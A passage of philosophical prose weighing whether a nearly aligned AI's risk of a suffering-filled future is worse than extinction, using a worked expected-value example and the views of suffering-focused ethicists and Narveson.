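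Whether a near miss is worse than extinction also depends on how much weight suffering gets. Suppose the best possible future is worth +1, an empty world is worth 0, and a future with as much suffering as the best one has happiness is worth −1. Suppose also that a nearly aligned AI has a 90 per cent chance of bringing a future worth 0.5 and a 10 per cent chance of bringing the one worth −1. A classical utilitarian, who weighs suffering and happiness equally, values this gamble at 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 and prefers it to an indifferent AI that leaves the world empty. Someone who gives suffering ten times as much weight values it at 0.45 − 1.00 = −0.55 and prefers the empty world. The two options are equally good when suffering counts 4.5 times as much as happiness.

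Some people hold that no amount of happiness can make up for torture, so they would consider any real chance of the worst future worse than extinction. Others share Narveson's view that there is no moral reason to create happy people, but think it very bad to create people who suffer. They can still want to prevent extinction for the sake of people now alive, but they have little reason to risk astronomical suffering to fill the galaxies with people afterwards.
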